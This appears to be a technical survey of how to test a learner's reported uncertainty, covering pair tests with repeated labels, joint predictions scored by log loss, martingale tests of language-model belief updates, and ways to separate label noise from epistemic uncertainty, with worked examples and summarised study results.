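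Snapshots of k labels reveal the first k moments of θ, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. Suppose half the scans in one group have θ = 0.3 and half have θ = 0.7. In a second group, 84% of scans have θ = 0.5, 8% have θ = 0 and 8% have θ = 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. Triples do too, because both distributions of θ are symmetric about 0.5. With four labels the groups differ, since all four are 1 for 12.4% of scans in the first group and 13.3% in the second.

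Two labels per input are enough to split squared-error uncertainty because θ(1−θ) has no power of θ higher than θ². The average of θ(1−θ) is 0.21 in both groups. The average entropy is 0.61 in the group with 30% and 70% scans and 0.58 in the other, but no number of label pairs could reveal that difference.

The sample sizes in the theory are larger than necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues' bound requires about 74,000 pairs per group to estimate the average of 4θ(1−θ) within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But this average is twice the disagreement rate, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, guarantees the same precision with about 740 pairs.

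As the number of labels per input, k, grows, vote shares approach the true probabilities. With two classes, a learner that exactly matches the distribution of vote shares has an average error of at most 1/(2√k) in probability, which is 0.16 for ten labels and 0.05 for 100. Some error is unavoidable if the learner treats vote shares as true probabilities. When every true probability is 0.5, a vote share is off by 0.25 on average with two labels, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with 100. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measures the gap between vote shares and true probabilities on artificial tasks where the true probabilities are known. Once a predictor closely matches the vote shares, its remaining error is close to this gap. The experiment does not show whether that error is smaller than the original predictor's.

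### Adding a spread to an existing classifier

Ahdritz and colleagues also give a method that needs no retraining. They group inputs by the classifier's prediction, sample inputs from each group, collect a snapshot for each sampled input, and use the resulting list of vote shares as the second-order prediction for the whole group. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a similar procedure to decide where to send each input. The statistics it stores for each group do not depend on the routing rule, so an operator can change the rule without collecting new labels.

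The two experiments, one on CIFAR-10H and one on FER+, used entropy to measure the error in the estimated label noise. FER+ is a set of about 36,000 pictures of faces, and ten people judged the expression in each. On FER+, Ahdritz and colleagues also trained networks directly on snapshots.

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H, added afterward | FER+, added afterward | FER+, trained on snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
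| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | Not reported | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | Not reported | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | Not reported |
| 50 | 0.026 | Not reported | Not reported |

An ensemble that used no repeated labels had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as the method with two labels. This is consistent with the result about pairs, because the entropy of a two-label vote share is a biased estimate. It is always either zero or log 2, so for a fair coin it averages 0.35, while the true entropy is 0.69. For squared error, a simple correction removes the bias.

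The decline in the errors with k is more informative than their individual values, which are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10H, reporting no label noise for any photograph should give an average error of 0.17, the mean entropy that Ahdritz and colleagues state. The errors in the table are therefore probably not simple averages over photographs. The "true" noise is also calculated from the votes. With ten voters and a true split of 50–50, the entropy of the vote share is on average 0.05 too low, an error that the comparison cannot detect.

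### How to run the test

1. Decide whose labels the learner is predicting, and write the instructions before anyone starts.
2. Sort inputs into groups by reported mean and reported spread, then draw fresh inputs at random from each group.
3. For each input, draw two people at random from a large pool. Have them work separately with the same information.
4. Average (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) in each group and compare the result with the average reported variance.
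5. Calculate the standard error from the variation between inputs. If each person labels many inputs, allow for that by resampling people as well.

The product in step 4 is safer than P(11) − P(1)² when predictions within a group differ. If the predictions are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 and are all exactly right, P(11) − P(1)² gives 0.0033, but the product averages zero. Errors in the mean also increase the product's average. A mean that is wrong by 0.1 throughout the group adds 0.01, so the auditor should check the mean first.

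Suppose 2,000 scans, each labeled twice, have a reported mean of 0.5 and a reported standard deviation of 0.2. If the report is right, 58% of the label pairs should agree, but only 1,100 pairs (55%) do. The average product of the two labels' deviations from 0.5 is 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.025 instead of 0.04, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. The reported spread is too wide, and the measured standard deviation is about 0.16.

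Collecting more labels per scan can reduce the total number of labels the test needs. Five labels form ten pairs, so about 40 scans with five labels each can detect the mix of 30% and 70% scans as reliably as 300 scans with two each. That takes 200 labels instead of 600. But 40 scans represent the group less well. If 2% of the scans in the group are unlike the rest, there is a 45% chance that the sample includes none of them.

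Ciosek and colleagues compare errors in the moments with the distance between whole distributions of pairs, and the two are similar on average over groups. But a small average error in the moments does not rule out a large error in one group, so the auditor should publish the result for each group.

### When the labels are not independent draws

If the second doctor sometimes sees the first one's note and repeats it, their labels agree more often than independent labels would. Suppose every scan is truly 50% and the second doctor copies the first one's label on 16% of them. The agreement rate is then 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58%, the same as for the mix of 30% and 70% scans without copying.

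Differences between doctors can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose all the scans are alike, so the true variance between them is zero, but half the doctors recommend a cast 70% of the time and the other half 30%.

| How the auditor chooses two doctors | P(11) | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at random for each scan | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both from the same half | 0.29 | 0.04 |
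| One from each half | 0.21 | −0.04 |

A variance cannot be negative, so an estimate clearly below zero shows that the labels are not independent draws from one distribution. An error that raises the estimate can't be detected this way, and it can arise when each clinic labels its own batch of scans. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that using separate groups of raters for separate batches adds variance. For comparing models on DICES, a set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the paper's simulation accounted for each rater's behavior across items.

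An auditor can check whether raters differ in their thresholds by using an identity from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). Two raters' total disagreement equals the difference between their positive rates plus twice the smaller one-sided disagreement. If one doctor recommends casts for 25 patients whom another would send home, and the reverse happens for five, they disagree on 30 patients. Their different thresholds account for 20 of these disagreements, and the other ten are about which patients need a cast. In the depression study, disagreement stayed near one in five after the researchers matched the positive rates.

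Language models are cheaper annotators than people, but they may share errors. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human readers had a kappa of 0.17, while two leading models from different companies had 0.60. An auditor who replaced the people with the models would conclude that the items differed far more from one another, and that the labels were far less noisy, than the human answers suggest.

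Shared knowledge has the same effect on the arithmetic but can be useful. Johnson and colleagues explain that, for this test, the input is whatever information makes the two labels independent. If both doctors have read a medical history that the classifier was not given, the test counts the resulting agreement as the classifier's ignorance. This is right for a hospital that could supply the history, but wrong if the aim is to judge what anyone could learn from the scan alone.

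### Taste, instructions and events that happen once

Some disagreement between labels comes from the people labeling rather than the input. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. The estimated reliability of a single rating was 0.138, so only about 14% of the variance in ratings came from differences between photographs. A pair test can check a learner's predictions of these ratings, but not whether a street is actually safe.

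When unclear instructions cause labelers to disagree, the disagreement can look like a difference in taste. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, readers had to decide whether later work had "substantially resolved" a question, but the instructions did not specify how skeptical to be. The paper proposes setting checkable criteria and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a model. Clearer instructions would change the true distribution of labels, so a learner's stated spread that passed under the old instructions needs a new test.

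Averages can also hide where people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts items by human consensus before comparing language-model judges with people. On code summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people significantly less than a held-out human rater did, both overall and on high-consensus items. To make the comparison fair, the study compared the held-out rater with the median of the other raters, since a pooled label is less noisy than one person's rating.

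Pairs are unavailable when an outcome happens only once. Two nurses who record whether a patient survived are copying one outcome rather than sampling it twice. Their labels always agree, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as ignorance, whatever the patient's true chance was. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this as a limit of the task. Repeated labels are easy to get when a small network learns to imitate a large one, because the large one can supply as many as needed, but the test then concerns the large network's probabilities.

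### Group variation and the learner's belief

The pair test measures how much the truth varies among inputs that the learner treats alike, which may not match what the learner believes. When an auditor adds a spread to an existing classifier, the result can pass even though the classifier never represented uncertainty about its probabilities. A developer could also pass by reporting the hospital-wide mean and variance of θ for every patient.

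An honest and reasonable belief can also fail the test. Suppose every scan has the same true probability, 0.5, and the learner correctly assumes that the scans share one probability but has to estimate its value. It starts from a flat prior and trains on 98 labels, 49 of them 1s. Its honest report for every new scan is Beta(50, 50), with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true variance between scans is zero, so with enough pairs an auditor would reject the report. If 54 of the 98 labels had been 1s, the mean would have been 0.55 and the average product 0.0025, matching the reported variance almost exactly. The scans all share one error, so labeling more of them measures that error more precisely but doesn't show how large such errors usually are. To find that out, the auditor would have to repeat the learning problem many times, with a new true probability and training sample each time.

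## Scoring joint predictions and updates

A hospital can observe each patient's survival only once, so it cannot get a second, independent label for the same patient. Labels from different patients can still test part of a reported spread if the learner also reports how its errors are linked across patients. For example, if a learner is unsure how to read images from a new X-ray machine, its estimates may be too high for all of that machine's scans or too low for all of them.

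A joint prediction expresses links between labels by giving a probability to a whole list of them. An auditor can score it with an ordinary proper scoring rule by treating the list as one label with many possible values.

### The probability of a list

The simplest list consists of tosses of one coin. A learner with belief Q, which has density q(θ), gives a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads the probability

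∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) q(θ) dθ.

Reports that agree on one toss can disagree widely on ten:

| Report | One head | Ten heads in ten tosses | One particular sequence with five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/2,772 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1/2 | 1/679 | 1/1,074 |
| Point mass at 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

A wide report scores better than a narrow one on lopsided sequences and worse on balanced ones, so neither width is always best. If the coins' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average log loss on ten tosses is 5.85 for Beta(1, 1) and 6.93 for the point mass. If every coin is fair, the average is 7.45 for Beta(1, 1) and 6.93 for the point mass.

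*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses log loss on lists in this way and shows why the links matter for decisions. In its example, a service recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type is practically certain to enjoy film A and dislike film B, and the other has the opposite tastes. Films C and D each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user, compared with 50% for A and B. A service that ranks the films one at a time recommends C and D, and about 13% of users like neither. The service would need a joint prediction to find that recommending A and B pleases practically everyone.

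### One coin is one trial

Tossing the same coin more often cannot replace testing more coins. Suppose a million tosses show that a coin's θ is 0.62. This rules out a point mass at 0.5 but barely helps us choose between Beta(1, 1) and the narrower Beta(5, 5). The density of Beta(5, 5) at 0.62 is only 1.9 times that of Beta(1, 1), so even endless tosses of this coin would favor Beta(5, 5) by less than a factor of two.

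Ten tosses of a single coin can easily favor the wrong report. The point mass scores better than Beta(1, 1) when three to seven tosses land heads, which happens five times in eleven even if Beta(1, 1) is right. With 50 coins, the average advantage of Beta(1, 1) is 1.08 with a standard error of about 0.28, which is enough to tell the two reports apart.

For a classifier, a new learning problem corresponds to a new coin. A single data set can contain many trials only if the learner's errors on different groups of scans are nearly independent.

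### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that can generate any number of learning problems. For each problem, a random neural network assigns a probability of label 1 to every point in a plane. The benchmark draws between one and 1,000 training examples from this network, trains a learner on them, and scores the learner's predictions on fresh points, either one at a time or ten together. The score is the learner's log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

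| Method | Excess loss on one label | Excess loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop (a separate bell curve for each weight) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates the weights of others) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow sampling from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

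A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss on ten should be about ten times its loss on one. The ordinary ensemble and dropout do no better than that, which means the disagreement within them contains almost no useful information about shared errors. Prior functions are fixed random networks, one added to each ensemble member. They keep the members from agreeing where data is scarce, and they helped most with small training sets.

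The joint score also predicted performance on a different task. In 50-dimensional problems, a learner repeatedly chose one of 1,000 actions and saw only the reward of the action it chose. Methods with a lower joint loss on ten labels earned more reward over 50,000 choices, while the loss on single labels did not correlate significantly with reward. The comparison excluded the slow sampling method because it took too much computation.

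These conditions are still easy, because Osband and colleagues tuned every method on the testbed's scores and the networks that generated the labels resembled those that learned from them. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the tasks as small-scale and artificial and treats the benchmark as a sanity check. A poor score on the testbed is stronger evidence against a method than a good score is in its favor.

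### Which inputs to score together

Ten random points in a plane are often close enough for the label of one to be informative about the label of another, but with more features this is rarely true of random inputs. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins that each have their own θ. If the bag holds a million coins, only about one in 22,000 lists of ten random draws includes the same coin twice. A learner that treats every toss as an independent 50–50 event therefore scores almost as well as one that learns from repeats. In an experiment with logistic regression, a standard model for two labels, even the best possible predictor had more than half the loss of an uninformed one on lists of 10,000 random inputs with five or more features.

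Dyadic sampling draws two inputs at random, then builds a list of ten by choosing one of the two for each entry and drawing a fresh label each time. If each list repeated only one input, a learner that wrongly assumed all inputs share a single unknown label probability would get the best possible score. With dyadic sampling, lists of ten distinguished good predictors from bad ones in every dimension tested.

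But dyadic sampling needs repeated labels, which a computer can generate only for artificial tasks. For ten real data sets, including handwritten digits and German credit records, the 2022 study reused the one recorded label each time an input appeared. This assumes that labels have no randomness. Suppose the labels of two scans are in fact 50–50. A learner that is correctly certain of this gives a list of ten copied labels from the two scans a probability of 1/1,024. A learner that wrongly splits its probability equally between θ = 0 and θ = 1 for each scan gives the same list a probability of 1/4. The study defends the assumption by citing a simple network's high accuracy on all ten sets. That is reasonable for clear digits but less so for credit, since a borrower's recorded features do little to determine whether a loan will go bad. The methods' scores on these sets had a correlation of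 0.94 with their testbed scores, but this shows only that the same methods do well when labels are treated as certain.

An auditor with one label per input can instead score different inputs that the learner considers closely related. What the labels then test is narrower than the spread. If two scans both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of s, and their true probabilities have a correlation of ρ, then

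P(both labels are 1) = 0.25 + ρs².

This equals 0.29 both for s = 0.2 and ρ = 1 and for s = 0.4 and ρ = 0.25. Longer lists don't remove the ambiguity, because as long as no input appears twice, the probability of a list involves only products of different inputs' θs and never the square of any single θ. The labels can therefore test the ignorance that inputs share, but not any that is specific to one scan.

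*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) studied these links for numerical targets. Wang et al. found that ordinary joint scores depended almost entirely on how good each single prediction was, and that inputs in random batches were nearly uncorrelated. So they replaced each method's means and variances with those of a reference model, kept the method's own correlations, and scored batches of the five inputs most strongly correlated under the reference model. They used each method in turn as the reference.

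One study ranked seven methods on eight real data sets, from 0 (best) to 6. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling from the posterior, had an average rank of 1.8, followed by ensembles at 1.9 and Gaussian processes at 2.0. Bayes by Backprop averaged 4.4 and dropout 4.7, although dropout did well on single predictions. Methods with better ranks also tended to choose better data points to label next when the test inputs were known in advance.

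Ensembles do well in Wang and colleagues' evaluation and badly on the Neural Testbed. The tasks differ, and so do the scores. Wang and colleagues substituted the reference model's variances, which removed most of the penalty for a spread of the wrong size. Their ranking is therefore evidence about which inputs a method treats as related. An auditor who wants to check the size of the spread needs the full joint score.

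Wen and colleagues disputed the claim that joint scores add little. They argued that a low joint loss, unlike a low single-label loss, guarantees nearly optimal decisions about the labels in the list. The guarantee is sound, but the 2022 study confirmed that a joint score on a few random inputs can be almost uninformative in high dimensions.

### What a joint prediction implies about updates

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a list is the probability of its first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Under Beta(1, 1), the chances of successive heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. A joint prediction therefore fixes how the learner should revise its mean after each label:

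| Report | Mean before any toss | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.545 |
| Point mass at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For any report with mean m and variance v, a label of 1 should raise the mean by v/m and a label of 0 should lower it by v/(1−m). Johnson and colleagues use this relation for pairs of labels for one input. An auditor can use it to test the report against the learner's own behavior by recording m and v, showing the learner a label, and comparing the revision with the formula. The label can be invented, because the test measures only how the learner responds to it.

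For a classifier that learns by retraining, the auditor can add labeled scans to a group and train again. If the report for a group is Beta(50, 50), 100 new labels should move its mean by about 0.035, measured as a standard deviation over many such groups. A standard deviation of 0.1 would mean that the learner reacts as if it were much less sure than it reported. Retraining also moves predictions by chance, for instance through new random starting weights, so the auditor should also retrain on the old data alone and subtract the variance this produces.

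A learner that doesn't store past data has a practical reason to get joint predictions right. Wen and colleagues prove that such a learner can make nearly ideal predictions one label at a time only if its parameters retain nearly all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future labels.

### Martingale tests of language models

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without retraining. If it does so as a Bayesian would, its predictions form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next prediction equals the current one. New evidence may move the prediction a lot, but the learner cannot expect it to move in a particular direction on average, because its current prediction should already reflect any change it expects.

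Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models the results of 50 coin tosses and sampled many continuations from each. The average of the generated tosses should stay the same however long the continuation, because the model receives no new information. Most models passed this test with 25 generated tosses, but deviations were more frequent with 100. The models also departed from Bayesian behavior on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on invented patient records. All the models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, dated from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

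The method is useful even for a model that reports no spread, because the auditor can estimate one from the tosses it generates. For a Bayesian learner, the share of heads in a very long generated sequence is a random draw from its belief about θ. In shorter sequences, the auditor has to remove the noise of the tosses. With a belief of Beta(50, 50) and sequences of 100 tosses, the shares have a standard deviation of 0.070, while the belief alone would give 0.050. Falck and colleagues checked whether the spread of these shares narrowed as they added tosses to the prompt. For GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model it narrowed more slowly than it should, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses.

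He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested how models change their minds while reasoning. A judge model read each text and rated the belief it expressed on a scale from 0 to 1 at different stages. The score is the slope M in the regression

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

If a model updates like a Bayesian, regressing its change in belief on its starting belief should give a slope of zero. A positive slope means that reasoning entrenches the model's first opinion. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a model that starts at 0.8 revises upward by 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, where the subjects were forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. When two copies of a model debated forecasting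 questions, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In forecasting, setups with slopes further from zero also had larger squared errors.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) found the opposite pattern when new data kept arriving. Five frontier models chose batches of experiments on seven data sets covering subjects such as protein variants and reaction conditions, and a judge model inferred from their reasoning which options they thought best. The slope was negative at every step, so the models overreacted to new data.

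A second measure supported the same conclusion. For a Bayesian, the average squared movement of a belief p equals the average drop in its uncertainty, p(1−p). A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back has a total squared movement of 0.18 but no net drop in uncertainty, and the models' beliefs showed this kind of excess movement. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices gave similar results to those inferred from their words.

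Akke and colleagues also corrected an error in the earlier method. If a judge rates beliefs with random error, an opening belief rated too high tends to be followed by an apparent fall. When beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rating errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect Bayesian gets a slope of −0.2. Such errors cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may even have hidden part of the effect. But a different bias could explain them. If a judge mistakes a firm conclusion for a stronger belief than a tentative opening, it would find entrenchment even in a model whose beliefs never changed.

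The two studies need not conflict, because He and colleagues mostly observed models elaborating on what they already had, while Akke and colleagues observed models receiving measurements. A model may well update too little in one situation and too much in the other, so an auditor should test updates under the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Coherent learners that are wrong

Bad starting beliefs can also produce a slope that looks like overreaction. For example, a learner might start at 0.8 on half of its questions and 0.2 on the rest, although half of the events in each group happen. Once it learns the outcomes, its average belief in both groups is 0.5, and the slope is −1. Every update was correct, but the starting beliefs were wrong. In the biochemical experiments, the models overreacted by similar amounts when the prompts concealed all the chemistry, so mistaken chemical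 knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These tests miss other faults. A learner that never revises has a slope of zero and no excess movement. One that always revises upward by the same amount also has a slope of zero, so it passes if the auditor checks only the slope. The learner with the prior Beta(500, 500), which was nearly certain that 70% coins were fair, also passes the update test. Its report implies that one head should move its mean from 0.5 to 0.5005, and it does. A joint score on real tosses of many such coins would expose this learner, because other reports would give those tosses far higher probabilities.

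When a learner's reported uncertainty and its revision disagree, comparing them does not show which is wrong. A network that reports Beta(50, 50) but jumps from 0.50 to 0.67 after one label may be overstating its certainty, or it may have a well-founded belief and update it badly. Still, when an auditor cannot calculate a learner's posterior, the learner's revisions are some of the best available evidence of what it believes.

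That evidence loses value if the developer trains on the test. He and colleagues suggest turning their score into a training objective, but a model could satisfy it by not learning at all. A developer could also compute the reported spread directly from the network's revisions, so the two would agree even if both were wrong. Training on a joint log loss is safer, because real labels determine the score and no report beats the correct joint prediction on average. Even then, training rewards accuracy only on the kinds of lists that the developer scores. According to the 2022 study, a learner can do very well on lists built from two inputs and very poorly on long lists built from many.

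## Separating label noise from the learner's ignorance

Many learners split their uncertainty about each input into an aleatoric part, which comes from label noise, and an epistemic part, which comes from the learner's ignorance. A hospital that wants fewer errors might pay for more training scans if the epistemic part is large, but would waste its money if nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. As with evidential regression, one label per input can show whether the total uncertainty is right on average, but not whether the learner has split it correctly.

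### How the formulas split the total

Most methods start from several candidate predictions, such as the five networks that put the chance of a cast at 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the usual reasoning. If the learner knew which candidate was right, it would have no epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of that candidate's prediction would measure label noise alone. Since it doesn't know, the formula averages the entropy over all the candidates. The epistemic part is the remainder:

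entropy of the mean prediction = average entropy of the candidates + mutual information.

Mutual information is how much an observer would expect to learn from the label about which candidate is right. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common entropy-based approach. The other common method is the law of total variance. For the five networks, the two methods give:

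| Method | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.095 | 14% |
| Variance | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.045 | 18% |

For a numerical target, each network usually predicts a mean and a variance. If two networks predict that a taxi trip will take 10 and 14 minutes, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric part is the average of the variances, 9, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means, 4.

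*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a Bayesian learner, the epistemic part equals the learner's expected regret, where regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The expected regret is the variance of θ for squared error and the mutual information for log loss.

A learner that reports Beta(1, 1) has no evidence that the labels are noisy, yet the entropy formula counts 0.5 of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty as aleatoric. That 0.5 is the label entropy averaged over every probability the learner considers possible, so it is a guess about the noise and only as good as the learner's beliefs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies several incoherencies in the entropy-based measures and questions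 whether total uncertainty is a sum of two parts.

With two labels per input, an auditor can directly check how the learner splits its uncertainty between label noise and its own ignorance. With only one, the auditor can still measure how much the predictions change when the learner is retrained.

### Retraining on other data

In their 2024 paper on evidential learning, Jürgens and colleagues compare reported spreads with a reference distribution, which is the distribution of predictions that an ordinary first-order learner would make for a given input if it were retrained many times on fresh random data sets of the same size. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the first-order learner estimates the probability of heads as the fraction of heads in 100 tosses. The reference distribution then has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so a second-order learner with 100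 tosses should report a similar spread. The reference depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm, so Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty.

In their main experiment, Jürgens and colleagues used artificial data with one feature x. The probability that a label was 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and all the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5. They trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and retrained the ordinary network 100 times for each number of examples to obtain the reference. They trained the evidential networks with two kinds of loss. One averages an ordinary loss over the second-order prediction, and the other scores only the mean prediction. They tested each loss with and without a reward for entropy.

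Without that reward, the averaged loss produced ranges that were almost single points. With it (at λ = 0.01), the ranges were wider but still far from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where the networks had seen no data. The loss on the mean prediction gave wider ranges in the run shown, but another run on the same data could look very different. A second experiment trained 40 networks for up to 15,000 passes through the same 1,000 examples. The parameters of the reported Beta distributions were still growing at the end under the averaged loss, and differed widely between runs under the loss on the mean. A regression task with the curve y = x³ gave a similar result, with accurate mean predictions and poor spreads.

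For count data, such as the number of patients per day, the labels do determine the reported spread. The second-order prediction is a Gamma distribution over the average count, and each Gamma distribution implies a different distribution of counts. But the best-fitting spread describes how much the counts vary beyond Poisson randomness. This is a property of the data and does not reflect how many days the learner has seen.

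Jürgens and colleagues also explain the effect of penalizing certainty. Minimizing a loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimizing the loss alone with a limit on the total penalty across the training examples. They call this limit an "uncertainty budget", though it actually limits the network's total certainty, because narrow reports have the largest penalties. A loss that rewards certainty pushes the total penalty up to this limit. So λ sets the overall amount of reported ignorance, and training determines only how it is distributed among the inputs. This may be why the order of the spreads can be useful even when their size is arbitrary.

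Their theorem on penalized losses shows only that, for every population, some λ gives the wrong report at some input. It leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would give the right one. The experiment is more informative, because the reports stayed far from the reference at all six values of λ between 0 and 0.5, but it covered only a single artificial task.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar check on real data by training evidential networks on samples of different sizes. Accuracy on held-out images rose with more data, but the average epistemic part barely changed. The aleatoric part varied with λ, even though label noise is a property of the data. This happens because the lowest-loss report itself depends on λ. For a fair coin, with log loss and a flat prior, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the report's aleatoric part from 0.19 to 0.248, while the true value is always 0.25.

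### A recipe for the retraining check

1. Divide the training data into separate subsets, for example 20 sets of 5,000 scans. Train the ordinary network on each subset with ten different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. For each test scan, calculate the variance across seeds within each subset, then the variance of the 20 subset averages. Subtract a tenth of the first variance from the second, because averaging ten seeds leaves some seed noise.
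3. Add the two parts and compare the sum with the epistemic variance that the second-order learner reports after training on 5,000 scans.
4. Change the sample size, the penalty and the seed one at a time, and record which of them moves the reported spread.

If the standard deviation for one scan is 0.04 across seeds and 0.03 across subsets, the total is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. With only 20 subsets, the estimate of 0.03 has a standard error of at least 16%, so the comparison can reveal only large discrepancies. It also applies only to learners trained on 5,000 scans. To extend it to the full 100,000, the auditor has to check how fast the variation shrinks as the subsets grow.

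| Change | A spread that follows the evidence | What the two studies found for evidential networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much data | Falls by about half | The epistemic part stayed almost constant |
| A different λ | Changes little | Both the spread and the aleatoric part changed |
| A different seed | Changes little | Large differences between runs for the unpenalized loss on the mean |

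### What retraining misses

Retraining shows how much predictions vary, but not whether they vary around the truth. The learner that started from Beta(500, 500) and tossed 70% coins 100 times is an extreme case. Its mean prediction would be about 0.52 for nearly every set of tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Its reported standard deviation of 0.015 more than covers that variation, yet its predictions are wrong by about 0.18.

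Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, build their argument on this gap. For a numerical target, the expected squared error of a prediction is

label noise + squared bias + variation between data sets + variation between training runs.

All terms but the first are epistemic, because they would be zero if the learner knew the true distribution. Bias can arise because no network of the chosen type can represent that distribution, or because limited data and regularization (restrictions that keep a network from following every detail of its training data) pull predictions away from it. Large networks mostly avoid the first cause but not the second.

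Bias also distorts the aleatoric part. A network that predicts a mean f and a variance s usually trains on the loss

(y − f)²/(2s) + ½ log s.

For a given f, the average loss is lowest when s equals the average of (y − f)², which is the true noise variance plus the squared error of f. (The main text of the paper prints a formula that counts the noise twice, but its appendix has the right one.) Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is wrong by 0.5. The network then learns a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, so it reports a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.1. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their means agree and the epistemic part is zero:

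| | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's report | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Correct split | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The total uncertainty is right, so checking it against fresh outcomes would not reveal the error in how it is split between label noise and ignorance. The calculation assumes that the network has not memorized its training data. A network that had memorized it would make almost no errors on that data and would therefore underestimate the label noise.

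Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with the curve y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise of variance x⁴. The curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and becomes simple with large noise on the right. A good split would therefore show ignorance on the left and noise on the right. But an ensemble of ten networks estimated substantial noise and little ignorance on the left, because regularization had kept it from learning the oscillations.

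They trained networks on 20 fresh data sets, with ten seeds per data set, to measure the variation that the ensemble should have reported. They also split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and used five seeds for each. The table gives each method's average reported epistemic variance. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the weights around the trained network.

| Method | Curve, 100 examples | Curve, 500 examples | Taxi trips (log duration) | Average bias, curve with 100 examples |
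|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation found by retraining | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.147 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.190 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.014 | 0.133 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.115 | 0.179 |

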